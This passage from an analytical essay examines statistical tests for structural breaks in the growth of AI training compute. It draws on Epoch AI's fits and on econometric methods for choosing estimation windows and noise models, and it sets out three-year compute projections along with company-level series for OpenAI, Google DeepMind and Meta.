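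Epoch AI's other check was cross-validation, which compares the curves by their errors on AI models left out of the fit. A curve with a spurious bend should predict the held-out models no better than a straight line, and often worse. In Google DeepMind's series, BIC favoured a break but cross-validation didn't, and Epoch AI kept the straight line. However, the held-out models come from every period, so cross-validation mostly tests how well a curve fills gaps between known points, and a curve can do this well and still forecast the next two years badly.

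### Problems with compute data

A minimum segment length, or trimming rule, prevents a line from being fitted to only one or two models at the end of the series. Econometricians often rule out breaks in the first and last 15 per cent of the sample. Epoch AI required at least ten models in each segment, but still got some absurd results when it refitted the curves to random resamples of its data. For notable models, the interval for growth after a kink ran from 3.9x to more than 100,000x a year. A longer minimum would stabilise the slope but make recent breaks impossible to find.

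Outliers can create a break or hide one. If the fifth model in the invented series had used about a third of its recorded compute, the F-value at the midpoint would drop from 5.6 to 3.7, below even the threshold for a break at a known date. An error of that size is plausible for a compute estimate that Epoch AI labels "Confident".

The standard tests also assume that each model's error is independent of the one before. Training compute may violate this, because a company that has built an unusually large cluster will probably use it for several models. Econometricians describe such persistence with an equation for the distance u from the trend:

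$$u_t = \alpha\, u_{t-1} + e_t$$

Here e is a new, independent shock. If α is 0, last period's distance does not help predict this period's. If α is 1, shocks never fade and the series wanders away from any fixed line. It then spends long stretches above or below a fitted line, so an ordinary Chow test will often find breaks where growth never changed.

Testing for persistence first is awkward, because a real break also leaves long stretches of data on one side of the trend line. *Testing for shifts in trend with an integrated or stationary noise component* (Perron and Yabu, 2009) introduced a test that doesn't require knowing α. For each possible break date, the analyst fits a trend with a break and estimates α from the residuals. If the estimate is within 1/√T of 1, where T is the number of periods, the analyst sets it to exactly 1. The analyst then subtracts α times the previous period's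 value from each value, which removes most of the persistence, and calculates a Wald statistic W for the break. The final statistic is the logarithm of the average of exp(W/2) over all possible dates. The test's false-alarm rate is nearly the same whether shocks fade or last. *A sequential procedure to determine the number of breaks in trend* (Kejriwal and Perron) extended the test to several breaks.

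The Perron-Yabu test suits the problem better than the Chow test, but short compute series give it little data. With ten periods, 1/√T is 0.32, so the test treats any estimate of α above 0.68 as 1. The equation also needs evenly spaced periods. An analyst would have to convert irregular releases into a regular series, such as the largest run per quarter, and a single developer would have no run in many quarters.

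In the lecture slides *Structural Breaks* (2012), Hansen points out that Andrews's critical values also require explanatory variables whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time, and that violating this requirement changes the distribution of the test. Compute data violate it because release dates only increase, so their average after a break is always higher than before it. Casini and Perron add that a change in the size of the errors can severely distort the test. That is a real possibility for training compute, since many recent estimates rest on second-hand reports or benchmark scores.

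Simulation reduces the reliance on printed tables. The analyst generates thousands of artificial series from a straight line, keeping the real release dates and adding errors drawn from the real residuals, then repeats the full search for a break on each. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose largest F is at least as large as the observed one. It accounts for the small sample, the trending dates and the search, but not for persistence in the errors, because they are drawn one at a time.

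Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) used this method in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of how well AI models design machine-learning experiments. They measured how much less compute a model needed than human experts to reach the same result, and fitted the trend to 17 models. They calculated F at every release that left at least three models on each side. The largest value, 26.5, came at the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and fewer than 0.1% of their 3,000 simulated series matched it. The doubling time fell from 14.0 months to 3.0.

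For Jaffe and Sherburn's second measure, the quality of the final result regardless of computing used, F peaked at 7.2. Andrews's large-sample table would put the p-value between 1 and 5 per cent, but the simulated value was 12 per cent, so they kept a single trend. For the first measure, they also searched for the break date again in every resample of their data, and only 48 per cent of resamples gave December 2025. The 95 per cent interval for the new doubling time was 2.3 to 4.8 months with the date fixed and 1.7 to 5.0 months with the date re-estimated, because fixing the date leaves out the uncertainty about when the break occurred.

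### The slowdown around 2018

Epoch AI's tests found no clear break in the trend for notable models as a whole. On data from 2010 to May 2024, a straight line scored better on the Bayesian information criterion than a kink (by 6.2 points), a jump (by 9.5) or hyperbolic growth (by 2.7). This result wasn't stable, however, as a jump beat the straight line in 46 per cent of resamples. With a typical scatter of 1.8 orders of magnitude, even a large change in growth would be hard to see.

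Among the running top ten models, a trend with either kind of break clearly outperforms a straight line. In the table, a negative BIC difference favours the alternative shape, and the cross-validation error is the mean squared error in orders of magnitude (OOM).

| Sample | Shape | BIC difference | Cross-validation error | Latest growth per year | Break date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten | Straight line | 0 | 0.74 | 5.3x | none |
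| | Kink | −37.9 | 0.63 | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) | January 2018 |
| | Jump | −44.2 | 0.60 | 4.4x (3.7x to 5.3x) | June 2018 |
| | Hyperbolic | +36.7 | 1.02 | not constant | none |
| Top ten without two AlphaGo models | Straight line | 0 | 0.53 | 5.3x | none |
| | Kink | −20.9 | 0.51 | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) | January 2018 |
| | Jump | −19.2 | 0.54 | 4.8x (3.8x to 6.0x) | August 2018 |
| | Hyperbolic | +39.1 | 0.76 | not constant | none |
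| Top ten language models since June 2017 | Straight line | 0 | 0.51 | 10.0x | none |
| | Kink | −14.9 | 0.42 | 5.0x (3.1x to 7.3x) | June 2020 |
| | Jump | −15.5 | 0.44 | 6.7x (3.5x to 9.3x) | June 2020 |
| | Hyperbolic | +18.7 | 0.64 | not constant | none |

The tables in Epoch AI's appendix label the intervals 90 per cent, but the accompanying text describes them as 80 per cent.

Epoch AI preferred the kink model fitted without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which gives growth of 4.2x a year since about 2018. It excluded the two systems as atypical because they were game-playing programs that used most of their compute to generate training data. Both date from 2017 and used far more compute than other models of the time, so including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. When they are included, Epoch AI gives 3.3x a year as the best fit in its text. That figure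 comes from the kink model, although in the table the jump model, at 4.4x, fits better, with a BIC 6.3 points lower.

The two AlphaGo systems could reasonably be kept in the data, because the definition of a frontier model does not exclude game-playing systems, and developers now use a growing part of their final training runs for reinforcement learning, in which models generate their own training data, as the AlphaGo systems did. But neither system stands out on Epoch AI's later list of 428 models, so that list favours the results that exclude them.

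Without them, the kink and the jump differ by only 1.7 BIC points, too little to choose between growth of 4.2x and 4.8x a year. Across the trend shapes and samples for the general frontier, the central estimates range from 3.3x to 4.8x a year, which would multiply compute by about 36 to 110 over three years. The date of the break is also uncertain. The interval runs from October 2016 to August 2019 for the kink and from September 2014 to June 2020 for the jump.

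The evidence that growth slowed is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate or date. For every definition of the frontier from the top 5 to the top 20, a trend with a jump had a BIC 38 to 53 points better than a straight line. But these samples overlap heavily, and BIC treats related models such as PaLM and its descendants as independent. With the AlphaGo systems excluded, adding a kink reduced the typical cross-validation error for a held-out model only from a factor of about 5.3 to about 5.2.

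Lohn had reached a similar conclusion in 2023 with the rule based on 10 per cent of the previous record. A kinked line fitted better than a straight one by 32 BIC points. Using the Akaike Information Criterion, Lohn put the chance that the straight line was better at one in fifty million, a figure that depends on the same assumption of independent errors. Lohn also used Epoch AI's data, so the result is more a check on the definition of the frontier than independent evidence. Epoch AI considered Lohn's rule more sensitive to outliers than its own.

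### Why growth may have slowed

Epoch AI suggested that researchers before 2018 had a "compute overhang", meaning they used much less computing power than they could easily have obtained. Once they found that larger models worked better, they could scale up quickly on small but growing groups of chips. Beyond about 1e22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, so growth slowed. Epoch AI called this explanation plausible but said it wasn't confident in it and lacked the information to identify the cause.

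Lohn emphasised cost and diminishing returns. In an analysis based on OpenAI's results for GPT-4, raising the training budget from 10 million to 100 million dollars increased the success rate on a set of programming problems from about 65 to 75 per cent. Lohn also noted that the gaps between the first four GPT models had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. An earlier brief, *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), argued that the growth OpenAI reported in 2018 could not last long.

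If growth slowed because developers had used up an overhang, it could settle at a lower but steady rate. If it slowed because diminishing returns were discouraging ever larger runs, it should have kept slowing. The largest estimated run grew about 25-fold from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 4 in July 2025, or 4x a year. That is close to the rate Epoch AI found after 2018, so the record up to mid-2025 shows little sign of continued slowing. But two uncertain estimates aren't enough to rule it out, and rising investment could have offset weaker returns.

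The break in June 2020 among language models has a simpler explanation than a second slowdown after the one around 2018, because language models had by then caught up with the largest models of other kinds. The interval for the date of the kink runs from April 2019 to December 2021. Fitting a jump instead of a kink gives almost the same BIC, but growth afterwards is 6.7x a year instead of 5.0x.

### Could a test find a break after 2023?

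There are reasons to suspect a recent change, including slower growth in chip sales since 2024, as Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports. A simple calculation shows how large a change in training compute would have to be for a test to find it. Suppose that growth had been 4.2x a year until January 2024, that the earlier trend was known exactly, and that six independent estimates followed at three-month intervals up to mid-2025. The standard error of the change in slope is

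$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i - \tau)^2}}$$

where τ is the break date, t_i are the release dates in years and σ is the scatter in OOM. The sum is 5.69, so a scatter of 0.3 OOM gives a standard error of 0.13 OOM a year. A 5 per cent test has an 80 per cent chance of finding a change of about 2.8 standard errors. Growth would therefore have to fall below about 1.9x a year or rise above about 9.4x. If the analyst had to search for the date, Andrews's critical value for a single changing parameter would widen those limits to about 1.4x and 13x.

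The actual scatter is probably larger, at about 0.7 OOM based on Epoch AI's cross-validation error for the top ten without the AlphaGo systems. With that scatter, a test in mid-2025 would have only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting a complete halt in growth in January 2024, even if the date were known in advance. Twelve quarterly estimates up to the end of 2026 would narrow the limits to about 2.1x and 8.5x for a known date, but developers have not disclosed enough to make those estimates.

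A break in 2025 or 2026 is even harder to test for. At least three of the ten largest runs on Epoch AI's list (Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok-2) predate 2025, so at most seven could fall after a break in January 2025. Epoch AI required at least ten models in a segment. Lowering the minimum to three, as Jaffe and Sherburn did, would allow the test, but the data would barely constrain the new growth rate.

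*End-of-Sample Instability Tests* (Andrews, 2003) covers changes so recent that only a few observations, or even one, follow them. Chow's earlier F-test also covers this case, but it is valid only if the errors are independent and normally distributed, even when the earlier series is long. Andrews's test compares the last few errors with those in every earlier stretch of the same length. It can indicate that the latest models lie unusually far from the old trend, but with one or two observations it can't distinguish a lasting change in growth from a temporary shift or a bad estimate of a model's compute.

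Because of the missing closed models, a search could also find a statistically significant slowdown in mid-2025, when disclosure largely stopped, even if training did not change. Simulated p-values would not correct this, because the simulated series would have the same release dates but no selective disclosure.

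## Forecasting when the trend has broken

An analyst who is confident that growth slowed around 2018 still has to decide which models to use for a forecast. Fitting the trend only to models released since the break makes the growth rate less certain because the series is shorter. Including older models reduces the estimate's random error but biases it towards the old growth rate, and either effect can be larger.

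### How far back to look

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) compares estimation windows by mean squared forecast error, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. This error is the sum of the squared bias, the variance from estimating the trend, and the variance of the future shock, which no choice of window can reduce.

The trade-off is easiest to see when growth each year equals an average rate plus an independent shock with standard deviation σ, a case that Pesaran and Pick, in *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, worked out. Suppose that average growth changed by Δ OOM a year, that v₂ years have passed since the break, and that the forecaster also includes v₁ years from before it. The estimated growth rate is the average over all v₁ + v₂ years, with

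$$\text{bias}^2 = \Delta^2\left(\frac{v_1}{v_1+v_2}\right)^2, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{v_1+v_2}$$

Post-break data alone give no bias and a variance of σ²/v₂. The longer window wins if its squared bias is smaller than the variance it removes:

$$\Delta^2\left(\frac{v_1}{v_1+v_2}\right)^2 < \frac{\sigma^2}{v_2}-\frac{\sigma^2}{v_1+v_2}$$

This simplifies to

$$\Delta^2 < \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{v_1}+\frac{1}{v_2}\right)$$

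The right-hand side is the variance of the estimated change in growth, so older data help if the true change is smaller than one standard error of its estimate. A test at the 5 per cent level requires an estimated change of about two standard errors. A break can therefore be too small to detect reliably but large enough that including older data makes the forecast worse. The rule is the same for every forecast horizon because errors in the growth rate from bias and from chance are both multiplied by the number of years ahead.

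For example, suppose a series has eight years of data before a break, four years after it, and yearly shocks of 0.3 OOM. If growth fell from 7x to 4x a year, the best window starts only one year before the break. If growth fell from 5x to 4x, the best window includes all eight years before it.

In more general regressions, Pesaran and Timmermann found that data from before the break are more useful when the break is small, when few observations follow it, and when the errors are larger after it than before. Errors in training compute data may well be larger after the break, since many estimates for recent closed models are imprecise. If the errors were instead larger before the break, the older data could add variance as well as bias.

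In practice, the forecaster doesn't know the size or date of the change. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated series of 100 observations and compared the squared error of different methods with that of a forecast from all the data. With a small break after observation 75, using only the data after an estimated break date reduced the squared error by 14 per cent. Averaging forecasts from many windows of the data, which doesn't require estimating a date, reduced it by 21 per cent. With a break twice as large, which was easier to date, using only the data after the estimated break reduced the error by 60 per cent and averaging reduced it by 44 per cent. When there was no break, averaging increased the error by 3 per cent.

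Pesaran and Timmermann also tried cross-validation, which picks the window that would have best predicted the most recent observations. They advise a minimum window of two to three observations per unknown parameter, which means four to six models for a line with a level and a slope, and the method needs further models to score the forecasts. A single AI developer rarely has enough large models for both.

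### Weighting old data instead of dropping it

A window gives every observation a weight of either one or zero. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2011), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, derived the weights that minimise the expected squared error. For a single break of known date and size, every post-break year gets the same weight, every pre-break year gets a smaller one, and the ratio between them is

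$$\frac{w_{\text{after}}}{w_{\text{before}}} = 1 + v_1\frac{\Delta^2}{\sigma^2}$$

In the example with a fall from 7x to 4x, each year after the break counts about six times as much as each year before it. *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks* (Anatolyev and Kitov, 2007) also keeps all the observations and lets the weights differ across the intervals between breaks.

If growth drifts a little every year instead of changing at one date, the best weights fade steadily with age. This is exponential smoothing, in which each year counts γ times as much as the year after it. Pesaran and colleagues showed that the right γ depends on how fast the underlying growth rate drifts relative to the noise:

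$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{drift}}}{\sigma} = \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{\gamma}}$$

A γ of 0.8 suits a growth rate that typically drifts by 0.22σ a year, or about 0.07 OOM if σ is 0.3.

For a break of unknown date, they averaged the optimal weights over all possible dates, treating each date as equally likely. In large samples, the weight on year t of T is approximately proportional to −ln(1 − t/T), and the final year gets the same weight as the year before it. With twelve years of growth, the last two years each get 20 per cent of the weight, and the first six together get 18 per cent.

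The table shows the typical error in each method's estimated growth rate for the twelve-year example, combining bias and variance. The average of windows is the simple mean of nine estimates, made from the latest 4 years of data, the latest 5, and so on up to all 12.

| Method | Needs the break date? | Error if growth fell from 7x to 4x, OOM a year | Error if growth fell from 5x to 4x, OOM a year |
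|---|---|---|---|
| Four post-break years only | yes | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Post-break years and one earlier year | yes | 0.143 | 0.136 |
| All twelve years | no | 0.184 | 0.108 |
| Average of nine windows | no | 0.146 | 0.109 |
| Weights for an unknown date | no | 0.138 | 0.115 |
| Best weights for a known break | yes, and its size | 0.131 | 0.104 |

After a small break, averaging forecasts from estimation windows of different lengths does nearly as well as using all the data, and after a large break it avoids most of the error that using all the data would cause. Pesaran and Pick found that averaging also beat relying on an estimated break date when the change in growth was smaller than the standard deviation of the shocks, but not when the two were equal. For economic growth in nine industrial countries, Pesaran and colleagues found that forecasts based on estimated break dates did poorly,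 while exponential smoothing and weights designed for an unknown break date did well.

The differences in the table are small compared with the error that remains. Even with the best weights, the forecast growth rate is typically off by more than 0.1 OOM a year, which becomes a factor of two or more after three years.

### Where the forecast starts

A forecast also needs a starting level. A straight line fitted across a slowdown rises too steeply and ends above the latest data, so a forecast read off the line starts too high. Forecasters can correct the starting level by applying the growth rate to the latest observation.

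Whether the correction helps depends on why the latest model lies off the line. Suppose that a company has just trained a model with three times the compute that the trend predicts. If the company found an unusually large budget for one run, later models will return to the line, and the forecast should ignore the gap. If it built a larger cluster that it will keep using, later models will start from the higher level. The persistence parameter α from the tests for a break covers both cases:

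$$\hat y_{T+h} = a + b(T+h) + \alpha^h u_T$$

Here ŷ is the forecast of log₁₀ compute h years ahead, a + b(T + h) is the fitted line, and u_T is the latest model's distance from that line. If α = 0, the forecast returns to the line at once, and if α = 1, it stays the same distance from the line at every horizon. With α = 0.5, a latest model that used three times the trend compute raises the forecast of compute three years ahead by only 15 per cent.

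Starting from the latest observation also makes the forecast depend heavily on one estimate. If that estimate is twice the true value, it doubles every projection. The largest known run is a particularly risky starting point, because a run is more likely to hold the record if its compute was unusually high or if its estimate is too high.

### Two models of the noise

The value of α also determines how fast the uncertainty grows. With α = 0, models scatter independently around a fixed line:

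$$y_t = a + bt + e_t$$

Once there are enough data to estimate the trend line precisely, a forecast for ten years ahead is almost as accurate as one for next year.

With α = 1, log compute follows a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Each year, the level changes by the average growth μ plus a shock n, and the shock's effect is permanent. Over five years the shocks add up, so the forecast becomes less certain with each year, even if the forecaster knows μ exactly.

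Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out the forecast error for the random walk. Suppose the forecaster estimates μ as the average growth over the past m steps and projects h steps ahead from the latest value. The error is

$$h(\mu-\hat\mu) + \sum_{i=1}^{h} n_{T+i}$$

If each shock has variance K², the estimate of μ has variance K²/m. Its contribution is multiplied by h, so its variance is multiplied by h². The h future shocks contribute hK². The total is

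$$\text{Var} = K^2\left(h + \frac{h^2}{m}\right)$$

When the growth rate is estimated from m past years, shocks contribute more to the forecast variance than error in the growth rate does at horizons shorter than m years, and less at longer ones. With seven past years and a three-year forecast, the two terms are 3 and 9/7, so shocks account for 70 per cent of the variance.

The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same short series. This multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3). The multiplier is 1.3 with ten steps and 2 with five, and the formula doesn't apply with three or fewer. The intervals come from Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution.

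Average growth in this model depends only on the first and last values, because the values between them cancel out. Overestimating the latest run's compute therefore raises both the starting level of the forecast and its growth rate. With m = 7 and h = 3, doubling the last value multiplies the forecast by 2.7.

### Pooling short series

A dozen observations can't show whether shocks persist. Farmer and Lafond had the same problem with technology costs, where many series had only 15 or 20 yearly values. They collected data on 66 technologies, including chemicals, memory chips, solar panels and DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

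They assumed that every technology followed the same kind of random walk, but with its own average growth and volatility, K. They forecast each technology's costs h steps ahead from successive past dates, using only the preceding m steps, and recorded the errors. Errors for DNA sequencing and milk aren't directly comparable, because sequencing costs are far more volatile, so they divided each error by the technology's estimated K and by √(h + h²/m). If the model is right, the results should follow the same Student's t distribution for every technology and horizon, which allowed them to pool errors from many short series to test it.

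The pooled errors fitted this pattern well once the model allowed for positive correlation between shocks in neighbouring years. The random walk also produced more accurate forecasts on average than a fixed line, especially at short horizons. Correlation between shocks widens the intervals. With a moderate correlation parameter of 0.5, the formula for this effect makes a three-year interval based on seven past steps about 22 per cent wider.

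A later test of the same method, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), used five-point windows and compared forecasts based on time alone with those based on cumulative production. The two usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Adding cumulative production, a plausible cause of progress, did not remove most of the shocks.

These results are only an indirect reason to take persistent shocks seriously for training compute, because the technology series are mostly yearly costs or prices for whole products, while a training run is a single decision by one company. Pooling data across AI developers would give more direct evidence, but developers share chips and investors, so their shocks are less independent than those of milk and memory chips.

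### A three-year projection

A projection from Grok 4, at 5e26 FLOP in mid-2025, shows how these choices combine. It uses Epoch AI's growth rates for the running top ten. A single trend line gives 5.3x a year. A line with a kink in 2018 gives 4.2x a year after the kink if the two AlphaGo systems are excluded, and 3.3x if they are included. The data behind these rates end in May 2024, more than a year before the projection starts, so the results are an illustration, not a current forecast.

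The width of the intervals has to be estimated from other data. The intervals below use Epoch AI's compute estimates for six of the largest training runs of their time: ResNeXt-101 (May 2018), GPT-3, PaLM, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Grok 4 (July 2025). Compute across these six runs grew by an average of about 4.6x a year under either noise model.

For scatter around a fixed line, the standard error of a prediction for date t* is

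$$s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(t^*-\bar t)^2}{\sum_i(t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

The six runs lie close to their line (s = 0.14 OOM), so the standard error for mid-2028 is 0.22 OOM. With four degrees of freedom, a 90 per cent interval extends 2.13 standard errors each way, or a factor of 2.9. For the random walk, the changes between successive runs, adjusted for the uneven gaps, give K = 0.23 OOM a year. The runs span 7.2 years, so the standard error is 0.23 × √(3 + 9/7.2) = 0.47 OOM, and the interval extends a factor of about 10 each way.

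| Growth per year | Compute in mid-2028, FLOP | 90% interval, fixed line | 90% interval, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3x | 1.8e28 | 6.2e27 to 5.2e28 | 1.8e27 to 1.8e29 |
| 4.2x | 3.7e28 | 1.3e28 to 1.1e29 | 3.7e27 to 3.7e29 |
| 5.3x | 7.4e28 | 2.6e28 to 2.2e29 | 7.4e27 to 7.4e29 |

The choice of growth rate changes the central forecast by a factor of four. The choice of noise model matters more, since the interval spans a factor of about 8 from bottom to top with a fixed line and about 100 with a random walk. For a one-year forecast, the two intervals would be similar, extending a factor of 2.5 above and below the central forecast with the fixed line and 3.3 with the random walk. For a five-year forecast, those factors would be 3.5 and 25.

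The K of 0.23 is plausible given Farmer and Lafond's figures for yearly shocks, which convert to about 0.10 OOM for transistors, 0.17 for DRAM memory chips and 0.36 for DNA sequencing. But we can't tell from six runs which noise model is right. The runs' scatter around the line is smaller than the error that Epoch AI's labels imply for even a "Confident" estimate, so errors in the estimates could account for all of the scatter.

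Both intervals describe only the largest runs, and selecting those runs makes the scatter look too small. A forecast for any model in the top ten would be much less certain. Epoch AI's cross-validation error for the kinked trend without the AlphaGo systems implies a 90 per cent range of about a factor of 15 in each direction, before adding uncertainty about future growth.

### Breaks that have not happened yet

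All of these intervals assume that average growth stays the same until 2028. The formulas include uncertainty from past scatter around the trend and from error in estimating it, but not from a future change in the trend, however likely the forecaster thinks that is.

Much of the literature on forecasting after a break openly assumes that there will be no break in the period being forecast. Pesaran and Timmermann make this assumption, as do Pesaran and Pick. *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO* (Lee and Seregina, 2023) handles past changes in how different forecasters' errors are related, but explicitly leaves future breaks aside. Pesaran and Timmermann note that allowing for a future break requires a distribution from which to draw the new parameters.

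A forecaster can allow for future breaks by simulating many possible futures. For each one, the simulation randomly determines whether a break occurs each year. If one does, it draws a new growth rate and applies it from then on. It also draws random values for the ordinary shocks and for the error in the estimated trend. After many repetitions, the middle 90 per cent of the final values forms the forecast interval.

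The chance of a break is largely a judgement. Epoch AI's data show one well-supported break in frontier growth in about 14 years, or 7 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one break in three years is

$$1-(1-1/14)^3 \approx 20\%$$

One break is very weak evidence for a rate. If we first assume that every yearly probability of a break is equally likely, one break in 14 years gives an estimate of 2/16, or 12.5 per cent a year, and a 33 per cent chance of at least one break over three years. Small breaks that the tests missed would raise both figures.

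The size of the change matters as much as its probability. Suppose compute grows at 4.2x a year until the end of 2026, halfway through the projection. If growth then falls to 1.5x, the largest run in mid-2028 uses 7.9e27 FLOP. If it rises to 10x, the largest run uses 1.4e29 FLOP. Both values lie outside the fixed-line interval for 4.2x. If such a break has a 20 per cent chance, with a rise and a fall equally likely, the nominal 90 per cent fixed-line interval will contain the outcome only about 77 per cent of the time. The wider random-walk interval will contain it about 87 per cent of the time.

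Forecast intervals based on past forecast errors can account for trend breaks without modelling them. Farmer and Lafond point out that several of their technologies had clear breaks, and that the errors they pooled include the resulting misses. They conclude that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Such intervals account for future breaks only if those breaks are about as frequent and as large as the ones in the past data.

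Some forecasters may be unwilling to put a probability on a break. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2020), in *Robust Forecasting*, developed forecasts that limit the worst-case loss across a set of plausible models, including models in which a parameter changes just as the forecast begins. Their method applies to discrete outcomes, such as whether any run will exceed 3e28 FLOP by mid-2028. Suppose plausible growth rates imply a chance of between 20 and 70 per cent. With squared-error scoring, a forecast of 45 per cent minimises the largest possible regret, which is the extra loss from not knowing the true probability. The answer still depends on which growth rates the forecaster considers plausible, because those rates determine the 20 and 70 per cent limits.

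## What the developers' own series show

A growth rate for the whole field is a good forecast for one company only if that company's training compute has grown at about the same rate. Few companies have released enough large models to check this.

### Three companies up to 2024

In 2024, Epoch AI fitted separate trend lines for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. For each company, it kept only the models that were among that company's ten largest at release. The last column below shows each growth rate, and the ends of its interval, compounded over three years.

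| Company | Period | Growth per year | Interval | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 2.5x to 10.2x (90%) | 150x (16x to 1,060x) |
| Google DeepMind | July 2012 to May 2024 | 4.9x | 3.8x to 6.1x (90%) | 118x (55x to 227x) |
| Meta | July 2015 to May 2024 | 7.1x | 4.8x to 10.1x (80% or 90%) | 358x (111x to 1,030x) |

Epoch AI describes its interval for Meta as a 90 per cent interval in the main text but as an 80 per cent interval in the summary table. If 80 per cent is right, a 90 per cent interval would run from about 4.3x to 11x.

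Epoch AI also had to decide which models to count under each developer. It treated Google Brain and DeepMind as a single developer from 2012, although they merged only in April 2023, and included models credited to Google or Google Research. It counted Facebook's models as Meta's. It dropped the model in the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used training algorithm, from OpenAI's series because the paper came out before OpenAI officially started and was meant to demonstrate the algorithm. It left out Anthropic because the company was newer and had released fewer models.

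Google DeepMind's interval is the narrowest partly because its series is the longest, covering almost twelve years compared with less than seven for OpenAI. But for most of Google DeepMind's series, the line is fitted to training runs that two laboratories chose separately.

Epoch AI concluded that growth of about 5x a year might apply to individual companies as well as to the field. All three intervals include 5x, but the data are also consistent with growth of 3x a year at OpenAI and 9x at Meta, which would lead to very different forecasts.

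### How much one series can move

Epoch AI also fitted a line to OpenAI's five flagship GPT models alone. It estimated that their training compute grew 10.9x a year, about twice the rate for OpenAI's wider sample. The interval runs from 4.0x to 62.6x a year, which compounds to between 64-fold and 245,000-fold growth over three years.

The high central rate comes mostly from catch-up growth between GPT-1 and GPT-3. From GPT-3 in May 2020 to GPT-4 in March 2023, compute grew about 67-fold, or 4.5x a year. Epoch AI noted that a slowing trend would fit the five models better than a straight line and considered the wider sample more representative of the company.

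GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, so compute grew by about 3.2x a year between the two models. But in a breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, the low values give 1.2e26 FLOP and the high values give 5.6e26. Growth since GPT-4 could therefore have been between about 2.5x and 5.4x a year, even if the figure for GPT-4 were exact.

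Google DeepMind has a longer record, but its estimated latest growth rate depends on the shape of the trend line. As before, a negative BIC difference favours the alternative to a straight line.

| Shape | BIC difference | Cross-validation error | Latest growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | 1.37 | 4.9x (3.8x to 6.1x) |
| Kink | −26.1 | 1.42 | 3.5x (2.5x to 9.7x) |
| Jump | −33.7 | 1.50 | 5.2x (4.2x to 14.0x) |

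Epoch AI kept the straight line because it had the lowest cross-validation error. Both alternatives put the break in January 2018, just after DeepMind's two very large AlphaGo systems of 2017, which probably influenced the date. Epoch AI also checked whether growth accelerated with Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, but found no decisive evidence, because the fits with a break showed either faster or slower growth depending on their details.

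Even with a straight-line fit, the typical error for a held-out Google DeepMind model is about a factor of 15, compared with 7 for a model in the field's top ten. A single company's top ten includes much smaller models, especially in the early years, when the company has released fewer than ten and all of them qualify.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, its predecessor in the flagship series. Each earlier whole-numbered generation had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that pattern.

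Epoch AI explains that until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. They then found better ways to train reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, the new methods let a developer cut pre-training compute by about 90% without losing performance. For example, a developer could match a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

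This explains how OpenAI could build a better model with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time, experimental compute and training data. Experiments on larger models take longer and cost more, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding.

OpenAI also had too few chips to spare for a run of 1e27 FLOP. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that such a run would take at least 200,000, probably more. OpenAI would have had to commit about half its chips for three months, when it also needed chips for experiments and for serving users.

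Epoch AI expected compute growth to return to its earlier trend, because post-training could not keep growing so much faster than the total. By one estimate, post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1 per cent of pre-training compute to the same size in eight months. After that, scaling post-training further would require a similar increase in the whole training budget. OpenAI was also about to receive many more chips. Epoch AI acknowledged that shortages of training data could prevent a return to trend, and that any return might be brief.

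All of this is inferred from outside the company, but it shows that a company's best model and its largest training run can follow different trends. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI, while the largest runs in the field grew 5x a year.

### GPT-6 Astra as a test

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It said the model came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). If "largest" refers to compute, Epoch AI was right that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5, but Astra's compute could still be well below the old trend.

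Testing whether training compute has returned to trend requires an estimate in FLOP. No public estimate appears to exist for Astra, or for two later models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists in a November 2026 test.

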